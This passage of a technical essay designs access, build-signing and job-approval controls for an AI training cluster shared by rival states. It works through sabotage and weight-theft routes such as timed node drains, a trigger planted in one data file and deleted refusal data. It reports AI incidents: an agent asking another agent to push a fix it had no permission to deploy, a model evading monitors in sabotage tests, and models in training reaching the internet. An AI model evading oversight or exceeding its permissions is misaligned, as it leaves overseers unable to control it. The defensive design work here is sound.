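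The slides don't give the criteria, sample size or margin of error for the estimate. Someone also had to judge what would have happened under different rules, and the engineers who presented the figure were promoting those rules. It also isn't clear what the 13 percent is a share of. The slides refer to "all outages in scope", while Google later wrote of "all Google-evaluated outages". If only half of the evaluated outages were in scope, 13 percent of those in scope would be 6.5 percent of all evaluated outages.

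The figure also covers a package of measures, including automation, safety checks, limits on the speed of changes, and safe proxies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. It combines outages the measures would have prevented with outages they would have made milder. It is reasonable evidence that restricting manual changes prevents some accidents at a large internet company, but it offers little guidance on deliberate sabotage of a training run, because a hostile administrator would look for whatever the restrictions still allow.

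### Routine tasks on a shared cluster

The table applies these ideas to five common tasks on a cluster shared by several states. Its entries are design reasoning. Draining a node means moving work off a machine and stopping the scheduler from sending it more. Mounting storage makes its files available to a particular machine.

| Task | Does a narrow command suffice? | Does it need approval? | What could one state do with it alone? |
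|---|---|---|---|
| Drain a faulty node | Yes, for one named machine with a recorded fault | No, up to a daily limit for each state; above that, someone from another state approves | Repeatedly interrupt a rival's job by reporting false faults |
| Restart a job from its checkpoint | Yes, if it accepts only the latest valid checkpoint and unchanged settings | No for the latest checkpoint; the states that own the job approve an older one | Discard days of work or bring back an earlier version of the model |
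| Read accelerator diagnostics | Yes, if it returns only fixed measurements such as temperature and error counts | No, for those measurements | Learn when a rival is training and roughly how many machines it uses |
| Change a network rule | Partly; it can limit the destination and duration, but the wider effect may be hard to see | Yes, a cross-national quorum | Open a route for copying weights, or cut a link that a job needs |
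| Mount weight storage | No; it can limit the machine and duration, but not what a person with root access does with the files | Yes, a cross-national quorum | Copy the weights, or alter them if the storage allows writing |

Draining a node can force a large job back to its last checkpoint, even though the command looks harmless. Suppose the job saves a checkpoint every hour and takes ten minutes to restart. An interruption at a random moment wastes 40 minutes on average, so six in a day waste four hours. A saboteur who timed all six just before a checkpoint could waste almost 70 minutes with each one, or nearly seven hours a day.

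The limit on draining nodes without approval should apply to each state as a whole. If every administrator may drain two nodes a day without approval, a state with eight administrators can drain 16. Czapiński and Wolafka describe software at Google that prevents too many machines from rebooting at the same time, even when the requests come from different systems. A similar check could also refuse to drain a node when no spare machine is ready to replace it, unless the job's owners agree.

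Restarting a job is safe only if the person restarting it can't freely choose the checkpoint. Czapiński and Wolafka point out a similar problem with reviewed software, where an engineer acting alone could still revert to an old version with a known security flaw. On a training cluster, an old checkpoint may be genuine but predate a correction that the other states insisted on.

Diagnostic commands that are harmless within one company can be sensitive between rivals. Google lets commands that list resource use run without approval, which makes sense when everybody works for the same employer. On a shared cluster, each state could see detailed figures for its own jobs but only the health of all other machines. Copies of an accelerator's memory should not count as diagnostics, because they may contain weights or training data.

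Network rules need more caution because a single change can weaken other protections. OpenAI blocks outbound traffic from its research environment except to destinations on an approved list. Adding a destination takes one short command, and an approver who sees only the new address may not know who controls it. The approver needs to see what traffic the rule would allow, from which machines and for how long.

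Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one of A's engineers gets approval to mount weight storage for a repair, and another gets approval to open a network route for a software download. Each request may look reasonable, but together they could let A copy the model. Approvers should therefore see every active grant held by people who answer to the same state, and the cluster could block certain combinations.

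### What these restrictions cost

Someone has to build and maintain every narrow command, and for rare tasks this may not be worthwhile. Beekley and Bird's team kept a manual process for replacing some credentials because automating it would have saved only a couple of hours a year. They required a colleague to approve the commands instead. A shared cluster might need to automate more, since doing a rare task from a shell may be too dangerous even if a tool would save little time. Google audits temporary grants partly to find out which new tools would make them unnecessary.

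A proxy adds its own risks, including errors in its policy and failures that block routine repairs. Google runs several copies of the proxy and keeps emergency contacts for the systems it depends on.

Waiting for approval is the drawback that administrators notice most. Beekley and Bird say that approval for an urgent command takes about a minute on their team. It will probably take longer if the approver works for another government and is asleep in another time zone. When a job stops on 10,000 accelerators, a 15-minute wait wastes 2,500 accelerator-hours. Common repairs should therefore run automatically within agreed limits, and states that want to approve the rest have to keep approvers on duty.

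Policies can also become too complex to understand. Barrett and colleagues warn that a very simple policy language pushes some decisions into the programs themselves, while a very general one is hard to reason about. They recommend always being able to tell whether a given person has access to a resource, and who has access to it overall. On a shared cluster, the states also need to know what all the people from one state could do together, including by acting in sequence. If nobody can work that out from the policy, the states should simplify it, even if some routine work then needs more approvals.

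For the shell sessions that remain, a transcript is an incomplete record. Barrett and colleagues note that investigators have to replay some full-screen programs to make the record readable, and that several sessions sharing one connection are hard to disentangle. A transcript may also show that an engineer ran a script called "repair" but not what the script did, and she may have deleted the file afterwards. Saving a copy of every script before it runs would help. An expert from another state could also watch the session live with the power to end it, although the expert might not recognize a harmful command before it took effect.

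## Checking software and configuration before it runs

An engineer who can't log in to a storage server may still be able to change the software that runs on it. On a training cluster, the service that saves checkpoints needs permission to read and write all of them. If the engineer adds ten lines of code that send each file to a second address and deploys the new version, the service will copy the weights with its own permissions. She never asks for root access, so no approver sees a request. Safe proxies have the same weakness, because anyone who can change a proxy's code can change which commands it permits.

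A cluster that trusts a job because of the identity it runs under also trusts everyone who can start a job under that identity. Google described this problem in 2019. Its solution, binary authorization, bases trust on the code instead, and lets a program run only if an approved process built it from reviewed source code.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google's version covers every service that Borg manages. According to Google's May 2024 account, the process begins when an engineer changes source code. Google keeps most of its code in one repository, which records every change. At least one other engineer must approve the change, and so must the owners of the affected system.

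A build then turns the source code into a program that machines can run. Google's build system runs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the builds. Build steps can contain arbitrary code, so Google also hardened the system to keep one build from affecting another.

Each build creates provenance, a signed record of the source code, build steps and dependencies (existing software that the program uses) that produced the program. The record also contains the program's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone can check whether a program matches its record.

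A container image packages the program with the files it needs. An engineer asks Borg to run the image under a service identity, such as the checkpoint service's. Only the employees responsible for a service can make this request. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, issues the credentials that jobs use to prove their identity to other services. Before issuing them, it checks the image and its configuration against the service's policy. If they don't comply, the job doesn't start.

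Linking the check to credentials helps even if someone starts a program without going through Borg. A checkpoint service launched by hand would have no credentials, so the storage servers could reject its requests. An administrator with root access might still steal credentials from a running job, so this check can't replace the limits on root access.

At least once a day, Google checks jobs that have already started against the latest policies. This finds jobs whose policy has changed since they started, and jobs that engineers launched with an emergency flag that skips the first check. The system notifies the service's owners, who must deal with the problem themselves. On a shared cluster, the owners might all work for the state that launched the job, so the other states should receive the notice too.

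These checks have to be automatic because of the scale. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second. People can exercise judgement only beforehand, when they review the code and the policy.

### What a policy contains

By default, a policy for a service on Borg has three requirements:

- Investigators can trace the image back to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
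- The code comes from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody has reviewed it.
- The configuration has gone through the same review, so an engineer can't change a program's settings when launching it.

The rule about configuration matters because the checkpoint service may already have a setting for where to send its files. The engineer could then steal the weights by changing that setting, without writing any code.

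Eighteen months may be too short a time to keep a training cluster's source code, since hidden behaviour in a model could take years to discover. The states could instead agree to keep the code for as long as anyone uses a model trained with it.

Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies. Some require only that code be traceable, which lets an engineer run unreviewed code but leaves evidence. Others turn the check off. Google also uses alternative controls for machine-learning code that changes too quickly to review before each run.

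A policy can turn off the check, so changing the policy is as powerful as changing the program, and Google treats every policy change as a code change that needs review. Without this rule, an engineer could loosen the policy, launch her program and then restore the policy. A draft by SLSA, an industry project for securing the way organizations produce software, describes a similar attack on a code repository, in which an administrator removes the protection on the main version of the code, adds a change and puts the protection back. Daily checks might catch the same kind of attack on a cluster, but only after the harmful program had been running for hours.

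On a shared cluster, loosening the policy for any service that handles weights should need every state's consent, just like a change to the quorum.

Google's experience also suggests enforcing the check early. Google first ran it in a trial mode that reported violations without blocking them. According to Lees and Chuvakin, the operations team spent more time fixing issues than preventing them, so new projects now typically enforce the check almost immediately. A new shared cluster has no old software to accommodate, so it could enforce the check from its first day.

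### The SLSA levels and an attack with valid provenance

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open specification that includes key concepts from Google's system. Organizations can use it to describe how well they protect their own software. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added levels for source code to the existing levels for builds (SLSA, 2025).

SLSA defines three build levels. Level 1 requires provenance, but an attacker can easily forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build by preventing builds from influencing one another or reaching the key that signs the provenance. SLSA's separate *Source* track covers source code, and its top level, Level 4, requires two trusted people to review every change to protected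 branches. A branch is a line of development in a repository, and organizations usually protect the one they release software from.

An attack in May 2026 shows why the difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated task ran their code with the trusted repository's rights before anyone had accepted the change.
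2. Their code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. TanStack's official release process loaded those files. The malicious code then took an identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages carried valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a check for the expected builder would have accepted them. The build platform didn't provide the isolation that Level 3 requires, and a platform that did would have stopped the attackers from planting files in the cache. Both release runs failed but still published packages, and an alert for that combination would have revealed the attack within minutes.

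Provenance with a valid signature is only as trustworthy as the build service that generated it. If the host state runs the only build service on a shared cluster, the other states have to inspect that service or build the software themselves.

### Signature checks in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that does much the same work as Borg, and OpenAI uses it to run its research clusters. Programs called admission controllers can inspect each request to run something and refuse it. Kubernetes has no built-in admission check for who built or signed a container image.

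*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a financial technology company, added such a controller. When someone asks to run a program, the controller lists the container images involved, uses each image's storage location to determine which key should have signed it, and verifies the signature. It also extracts signed details, such as the repository, branch and build system, and checks them against a policy. In Block's tests, the controller rejects unsigned images, images signed with the wrong key, and correctly signed images whose details list the wrong build system.

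The controller has ten seconds to check all the images in a request. Block checks them in parallel and stores each result for up to an hour, since one update can start many copies of a program at once. Someone could move an image's label to a different image within that hour, so a shared cluster should identify images by hash rather than by label.

If the check itself breaks, Block's cluster normally refuses the request, and the engineer can try again once the fault has passed. But Block also has an alert for when repeated errors cause the controller to "fail open", or allow requests without a completed check, in system namespaces, the parts of the cluster reserved for its own software. This can be sensible within one company, because a cluster that can't restart its own basic services may not recover. It would be dangerous on a cluster shared by rival states, because one state could overload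 the controller on purpose and then start a privileged program. The states could instead keep a short list of essential programs, approved in advance by hash, that may start while the controller is down.

### Merge and commit rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

As of 2024, OpenAI required multi-party approval to add changes to its deployment branch. It also restricted who could create or start the automated processes that build and test its research infrastructure, because those processes have access to secrets such as passwords. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. Such enforcement can undo changes made by hand, so a saboteur would have to repeat them or get them into the approved version.

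In 2025, Anthropic described similar rules for repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes needed additional reviews, and designated teams owned the critical parts of the code. The company also required engineers to sign every commit (a recorded set of changes). A signature shows whose key signed the commit, but not whether a second person has read the code. A thief who has only an employee's password can't sign with that employee's key, and so can't submit code in their name.

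To save time, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For example, Claude re-reviewed small updates to changes that had already been approved. Anthropic's build process also used signature verification based on SLSA.

AI now writes and reviews much more code. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents, each with a narrow focus, review every proposed change. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 percent. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

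Some codebases still strictly require human approval. Elsewhere, people check a sample of the automated approvals, with more attention to risky code. New AI reviewers begin by posting comments for people to approve, and staff test them by trying to insert malicious changes.

These figures suggest that AI reviewers find many mistakes, but they are weak evidence that the reviewers would catch sabotage by someone who knows how they work. A change written to deceive one agent may also deceive others that use the same underlying model, so Clinton's argument that separate agents don't share biases and blind spots seems too optimistic in that case.

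Clinton also describes an agent that investigated faults but had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review caught the request. Anthropic concluded that agents need boundaries on what they can access and do, including which other agents they can contact.

AI also complicates the rule that someone other than the author must review a change. If an engineer asks Claude to write code and then approves it herself, two names may appear in the record, but only one person has consented. A shared cluster should count the person who gave the instructions as the author. An AI review, like any other automated approval, shouldn't count towards the quorum. The model may not be neutral, because the company that develops it is subject to one state's laws.

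### Three designs for several states

The following three designs for a shared cluster are design reasoning.

The simplest check is to require reviewers from two states for every change. The repository would record who wrote and approved the change, and the cluster's policy would look up which states those people answer to. If one state tried to add something harmful, an engineer from another state might notice. But reviewers see only the source code, and the build service could produce a program that doesn't match it. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA cites, the attackers compromised a build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. If the host state controls the build service, it could do the same even after an honest review.

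To solve this problem, two states each build the program from the same source code on their own machines and publish the hash. The cluster accepts the program only if the hashes match.

This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. Many builds aren't, often for harmless reasons. For example, if a build writes the current time into the program, two builds a minute apart will have different hashes. Engineers have to remove every such difference and use exactly the same versions of the compiler and every dependency.

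SLSA doesn't require matching builds, partly because some software is hard to reproduce. It also warns that the builders must be independent. If two states use the same flawed build software, they could produce the same compromised program, so matching hashes wouldn't show that the program is safe. The owner of closed-source software would also have to let foreign builders see the code. This is reasonable for the cluster's shared infrastructure, but a state may refuse to reveal its own training methods.

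When two hashes differ, the comparison doesn't show which build is wrong. A state could also publish a false hash to delay an update. A third state can help by repeating the build, since anyone with the same inputs should get the same hash.

Requiring a signature from each state's key gives the states direct control over what runs. Lees and Chuvakin describe policies under which a program needs signatures from several parties, such as the build system, a vulnerability scanner and a testing team. An attacker who compromises the scanner still can't supply the other signatures. On a shared cluster, each state could hold one of the keys, and every machine would refuse a program unless it had all the signatures. Provided that the machines carry out this check, the host state couldn't install its own version of a program even if it controlled the repository and the build service.

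A signature proves only that somebody used the key. The signing state might not have read the code or built the program itself, and a thief could have signed with a stolen key. The May 2026 TanStack attack reached two employees' devices at OpenAI, and the affected repositories included signing certificates for the company's apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign of misuse, but the company decided to replace the certificates. It waited 30 days before fully revoking the old ones, because immediate revocation could have blocked legitimate apps. Similarly, if state A on a shared cluster cancels a stolen key at once, every program it signed with that key will fail the next check. A should therefore keep a replacement key ready and re-sign the essential programs first.

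The table compares the designs when the cluster uses only one of them and has three member states.

| Problem | Reviewers from two states | Matching builds in two states | A signature from each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer submits a harmful change | Stopped if the foreign reviewer recognizes it | Not stopped, since both states build the same harmful code | Stopped only if a signing state examines the change |
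| The host state alters the program during the build | Not stopped | Stopped, if the other builder is independent | Stopped only if another state checks the build |
| Someone replaces the program after the build | Not stopped | Stopped, if machines check the agreed hash | Stopped |
| One state refuses to cooperate with a repair | The other two can continue | Either building state can block it | Any state can block it |

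In the strictest design, each state reviews the change, builds the program and signs it only if every hash matches. This would be excessive for a tool that displays temperatures, but it is reasonable for software that has full control of every machine.

### A network driver on every node

A network driver is the software an operating system uses to control a network card. It usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with full access to the machine. During training, the driver helps move parts of the model between servers. A harmful driver could copy or corrupt those parts or interrupt the job, so installing one on every server is at least as serious as granting root access to the whole cluster.

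Consider a cluster of 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. The driver has a fault that crashes a joint training run twice a day, and an engineer from state A has written a 40-line repair. Under the strictest design, the repair would go through these steps:

1. **Submission.** The engineer signs the commit and attaches the fault reports. The proposal also names the exact compiler and dependencies for the build.
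2. **Review.** Another engineer from A and one each from B and C read the change. C's reviewer notices a new debugging option that can send copies of network traffic to another machine. It may be innocent, but the repair doesn't need it, so she asks the author to remove it. The edit cancels all earlier approvals, and everyone reviews the final version.
3. **Builds.** The three states build the driver separately. C gets a different hash because its build has recorded the name of a local folder. The engineers correct this in the shared build instructions, which also need review, and all three build again. This time the hashes match.
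4. **Signatures.** Each state signs the hash together with the driver's settings, the type of server and an expiry date for installation. The signatures stay in a separate file, because adding them to the driver would change its hash.
5. **Trial.** The cluster installs the driver on one spare server and then on a dozen others, which run test jobs with artificial data. Engineers from all three states compare the results with those of the old driver.
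6. **Installation.** At the job's next restart, the remaining servers receive the driver. Each one checks the hash and all three signatures before loading it.
7. **Later checks.** Every day, the cluster compares the driver on each server with the approved hash and reports any difference to all three states.

The states should also permit the servers to reload the old driver if the new one fails, but only for a limited time.

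During a four-day approval process, two crashes a day on 10,000 accelerators would waste about 53,000 accelerator-hours, or about 13,300 a day, if each crash wastes 40 minutes on average, as in the earlier example of draining nodes. The states could shorten the process by keeping their build systems ready and agreeing on reviewers in advance. They could also lose less work by saving checkpoints more often while they wait.

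The network card may also need firmware from its manufacturer, which probably won't share the source code. Without the source code, the states can't review or rebuild the firmware. They can only check that they all received the same file, test it and decide whether to trust the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based in one of the member states, the others may find it hard to trust.

### What can pass every check

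Three reviewers can approve code that none of them understands. Google says code review has limits as a security measure and works best alongside others, such as automated testing. C's reviewer might easily have missed the debugging option in a 4,000-line change. Smaller changes help, and reviewers can ask the author to explain any part they don't understand. The states could also plant harmless test flaws in some proposals to measure how often reviewers find them, much as Anthropic tests its AI reviewers. Even then, a skilled attacker could disguise a flaw as an ordinary mistake and plausibly deny any bad intent.

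Third-party code is harder to judge because the cluster's own engineers didn't write it. When Google imports it, it checks that the change is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version, but it often lacks the review controls for each outside developer's change that it has for its own code. SLSA's build levels don't cover dependencies, so a Level 3 program can contain a library with no protection.

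Installing the latest version of a package can also be risky. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that can block packages until they reach a minimum age, but the two employee devices affected in May 2026 hadn't yet received them. A waiting period gives others time to discover an attack, but it delays urgent security fixes and doesn't protect against a flaw that stays hidden for years. For the most sensitive servers, the states could use fewer dependencies and review those line by line.

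Finally, a program can do what its reviewers expected and still cause harm. A file-copying tool will copy weights if its user has permission to read them. An interpreter, which runs scripts in a language such as Python, can pass every check and then run a script nobody has reviewed. The policy therefore has to cover scripts and settings as well as programs.

Even this doesn't cover code that an AI model writes during training, which reviewers can't approve in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for such code, to limit what it can reach. Approving a training program also doesn't protect against poisoned data, which the program will learn from as readily as from good data.

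## Approving the launch of training jobs

An approved training program can produce very different models, depending on the data and settings it receives. The same program, with the same hash, could train a small test model on Monday and continue a joint run on a few thousand altered documents on Tuesday. Approvers who checked only the program would see no difference between the two jobs. Approvers also need to know what the program will read, which model it will start from, where it will run and where it will save the result.

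### Why ordinary release rules fit badly

Google's default rules require engineers to review a program's settings along with its code. This works for a service whose settings rarely change. But a researcher looking for a good learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, may try twenty values in an afternoon, and a colleague would have to review each one.

Google makes an exception for iterative machine-learning development, which it considers poorly suited to human review before deployment. It doesn't describe the controls it uses instead, so other organizations can copy the exception more easily than those controls. Its looser rules for jobs without sensitive data would cover many small experiments on a training cluster, but not a large run, which creates sensitive data every time it saves a checkpoint.

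Long training runs restart often. If a run on 10,000 accelerators restarts six times a day and each restart waits 15 minutes for an approver in another country, the cluster loses 15,000 accelerator-hours a day. Over 60 days, the approvers would see almost the same request 360 times, and they would probably stop reading it long before the run ended.

Data is harder to review than code because there is so much more of it, and a harmful document can look ordinary. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes automated screening. People would then review what the software flags, or a sample of it if there is too much. They concede in the draft that the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated attackers. On a shared cluster, approving a dataset therefore partly means trusting the state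 that supplied it. The other states can at least screen it with their own tools, so an attacker has to get past several different filters.

### A sample job manifest

A job manifest fully describes a training job: its program, settings, data, identity, machines and output location. Borg job configurations at Google already list the container images, parameters and scheduling requirements. The manifest below, for a joint run by states A, B and C, includes more. Both the manifest and the approval scheme built on it are proposed designs, not a company's practice.

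| Field | Sample entry | Example of a change to this field alone | Does the change void the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | One hash, with build provenance | A new line of code saves a second copy of the weights | Yes |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.0003, random seed 41, a checkpoint every hour | The learning rate falls to 0.00025 | No, within an agreed range |
| Data | One hash covering 4,096 files | Someone replaces one file | Yes |
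| Starting checkpoint | One hash | The job starts from a different model | Yes, but a restart may use the run's own latest checkpoint |
| Service identity | "joint-train", which can use only joint data and joint storage | The job runs under an identity that can also read C's private data | Yes |
| Machine count | 1,250 servers | The job restarts on 1,240 servers after a fault | No for a small reduction, yes for any increase |
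| Network access | None outside the cluster | The job may contact one outside address | Yes |
| Output location | A store under joint control | Checkpoints go to a store that A administers | Yes |

A single hash can cover all the data. The cluster hashes each of the 4,096 files, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats until one hash remains. This takes 12 rounds of pairing, since 2¹² = 4,096. A change to any file changes the final hash. A server that loads one file can check it against the approved hash using 12 other hashes, without reading the rest of the data.

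The hash fixes what the files contain, but the order in which the program reads them can also affect the model. The settings therefore include the random seed, a number that determines how the program shuffles its data.

The cluster should block a job's access to any file, setting or storage location that its manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an engineer could change what the job does without editing the manifest, by putting new instructions in a file that the program opens at start-up.

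In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The manifest for such a job needs extra fields because the model generates much of the data during the run, so nobody can hash it in advance. The manifest can instead fix the tasks, the programs that grade the answers, the tools the model may use and the sandbox (the restricted environment in which its code runs). The grading programs need to be included because changing one can redirect the training as thoroughly as changing the data.

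### One approval for a whole run

If approvers simply signed the manifest, even a routine restart would invalidate their signatures, because the job would start from a newer checkpoint. A more practical arrangement is to approve an envelope, meaning a set of permitted manifests for one run. The states approve it once, under the quorum rule for jobs that affect all of them. Afterwards the launch software starts a job without asking anyone if it meets these conditions:

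- every fixed field matches the approved value;
- every adjustable number x stays within its limits, x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max;
- the starting checkpoint is the approved one or the latest that this run has produced;
- the run has not used up its total allowance of accelerator-hours, and the approval has not expired.

Checking the third condition means recognizing a checkpoint that didn't exist when the states gave their approval. Each time the job saves a checkpoint, the checkpoint service can sign a record containing the new checkpoint's hash, the previous checkpoint's hash and the hash of the manifest in use. When the job restarts, the launch software follows these records back to the approved starting point. If someone has substituted other weights, their hash won't match the records.

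The limits should be measured from the originally approved value rather than the most recent one. If the rule allowed any change of up to 10 percent from the current learning rate, ten increases of 10 percent would multiply the rate by about 2.6, and 25 would multiply it by almost 11, with every increase within the limit.

Approving an envelope means consenting in advance to every launch inside it. A's engineers can choose any of those launches later, so B and C should judge the envelope by the worst launch it allows, whatever run A says it plans. An envelope that is too wide effectively gives A a standing privilege until it expires, while one that is too narrow puts the approvers back to reading six requests a day. The states could start with a narrow envelope and use the first few weeks of requests to decide which limits to relax.

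Checking each field separately can also miss harmful combinations. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in current accelerators, which have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. One research design they cite has the chip's firmware attest to the whole sequence of tasks. Before signing an envelope, the states could run a small copy of the job with several fields set to the extremes of their ranges at once.

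### Three changes to a running job

In the sample run, the agreed learning rate is between 0.0001 and 0.0004. In the third week training becomes unstable, and an engineer from A lowers the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00025. The job restarts within minutes, and B and C receive a record of the change. If she types 0.003 instead, the launch software rejects the change. A tenfold increase could quickly ruin the model. Someone could still do deliberate harm within the range, such as by keeping the rate at 0.0001 to slow the training down, so the states should also limit how often one state's staff may change it.

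Next, one of the 4,096 data files becomes unreadable. Restoring an identical copy from a backup leaves the hash unchanged, so the job can continue automatically. If A offers a "cleaned" version of the file, the hash changes and the states have to approve it. Although the file is only 0.02 percent of the total, an attacker could use it to teach the model to respond to a phrase that appears nowhere else in the data.

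If the envelope lets a job skip damaged files, it needs a separate limit for each kind of data. With a single limit of one percent, a job that reads 4,000 files could skip 40. If all the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests are in 30 of those files, a person with access to the storage could damage those 30 and remove the whole category without exceeding the limit.

Finally, the joint store fills up, and an engineer proposes sending new checkpoints to a store that A administers. A would then receive a copy of the weights every hour. A reviewer interested only in training might not object, because the finished model would be identical. A new output location should therefore always void the approval. To avoid having to decide under pressure, the states can name a second jointly controlled store at the start.

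Encryption also helps, provided no state holds the key alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the measures that protected the development of Astra, its first model with what the company calls critical cybersecurity capability. The company also required models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before internal use. A shared cluster could similarly require separate permissions to train a model and to run it.

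### Weight enclaves and the network for experiments

Even with a generous envelope, approval would be too slow for everyday research. The SL5 draft deals with this by dividing the computers on a network with no outside connections into two areas.

Weight enclaves contain the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models, whether to train them, run them or study their internals. Only tested and signed code runs there. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a few lines of code and sees the result at once.

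The rest of the network is for rapid experiments, including ones that run code without full human review. Its main intended use is automated research, in which AI models write and run the experiments. Those experiments run on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges.

This division makes debugging harder. An engineer can't experiment on a failing run inside the enclave, so she has to reproduce the fault elsewhere with a less sensitive model, write a fix, test it and have it signed. Some faults appear only when thousands of accelerators work together, and she may not be able to reproduce those at all. Narrow diagnostic commands would be particularly useful for these faults.

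Under the draft, each enclave must be in a single building, and transfers too large for its outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training across several sites infeasible. They mention daily exchanges of physical media as one possible way to spread reinforcement learning over several sites, but call the idea speculative. A joint run by member states would therefore probably have to take place entirely on the host state's territory, which would prevent them from protecting themselves by each housing a third of the machines.

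On a shared cluster, any job that uses joint weights could need an approved envelope, while experiments start automatically within each state's allowance. The allowance has to limit the combined size of all of a state's jobs. With a limit of 64 accelerators per job and no overall limit, a state could run 50 jobs at once on 3,200 accelerators and train something much larger than an experiment.

OpenAI already automates some of this work. In 2024, it described admission policies for its research clusters that restricted containers' privileges and network access. It ran some riskier tasks in gVisor, which adds another layer of isolation between a container and the machine. Such policies suit experiments because nobody has to wait for an approver, but they control only what a job can access, regardless of what it trains. A shared cluster would need a second admission check that compares a large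 job's manifest with its envelope.

### AI agents as requesters

Under the rule in the last section, the person who gives an AI its instructions counts as the author of its code. The same rule works for jobs that an AI agent writes and submits, so each request should name that person as responsible. The agent should also have its own service identity, so that investigators can see what it did. If the agent starts a second agent, that agent's requests should name the same person. The launch software can reject any request that it can't trace to a person.

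Naming a person on a job doesn't show that she agreed to it. An engineer who tells an agent on Monday to find out why a run is unstable hasn't agreed to whatever jobs it submits on Thursday. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

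Launches inside an envelope can go ahead on the engineer's general instruction because the states have already accepted them. For any other launch, she should read and sign the manifest herself. Until she does, the agent's request doesn't count toward the quorum. An agent, one approver from A and one from B count as only two people, so they don't satisfy a rule that requires three.

When any two states can approve an action, state C depends on state B to notice when state A proposes something harmful. If B lets an agent approve jobs on its behalf, and A can deceive that agent with a carefully worded manifest, C suffers for a decision it had no part in. B might argue that it should be free to delegate because it alone bears the consequences of its agent's mistakes, but the quorum also protects states that take no part in the approval.

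Like AI code reviewers, the states' agents may share a weakness if they use the same underlying model, and one deception could then get all of them to approve.

OpenAI's overview of Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. These were adversarial tests, and in other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Still, a model that can hide sabotage when asked is a poor choice to approve training jobs if nobody checks its decisions.

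Agents can still help with review by comparing a manifest with thousands of earlier ones in seconds and pointing out unusual settings that a tired engineer would miss. Each state could require its own agent to check a manifest before a person signs it. The agent's objections could delay the launch, but the person could overrule them, and only the person could approve the job.

Prohibitions in the launch rules should apply to software as well as people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the US government's insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person" or to personnel, and so may not cover AI models. "Person" is the right word in a rule about who can approve a job, but a prohibition such as "no person may change the output location" would leave AI agents free to change it.

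### OpenAI's pauses and monitoring since August 2026

Jobs approved before launch may need another review after an incident. In 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In its account of August 18, OpenAI says it immediately paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately whether each type of job could resume. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

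OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly and designed new network controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service isn't enough for an attacker to reach the internet.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some runs that used tools. Small detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

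The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, so the figure doesn't apply to a whole training run. If a reinforcement-learning job used 6,000 accelerators to generate the model's attempts, monitoring would need roughly another 1,200. States that want monitoring should include those machines in the manifest, or they will later have to choose between a slower run and less monitoring.

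The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On September 20, a model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server, a computer that translates web names into addresses. The company took 2.5 hours to end the episode (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). This is longer than the two 30-minute periods combined, although those begin only once the monitoring has detected something. The company then paused its top training work for 11 days (Constantin, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, 2026).

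This incident shows that a job manifest can't enforce the restrictions it lists. A manifest for that run could have said that the job had no internet access, and every approver could have signed it in good faith, but only the network's configuration could have enforced that restriction. Before a large launch, a shared cluster should therefore run a test job that tries to reach the internet, and each state should be able to supply its own test.

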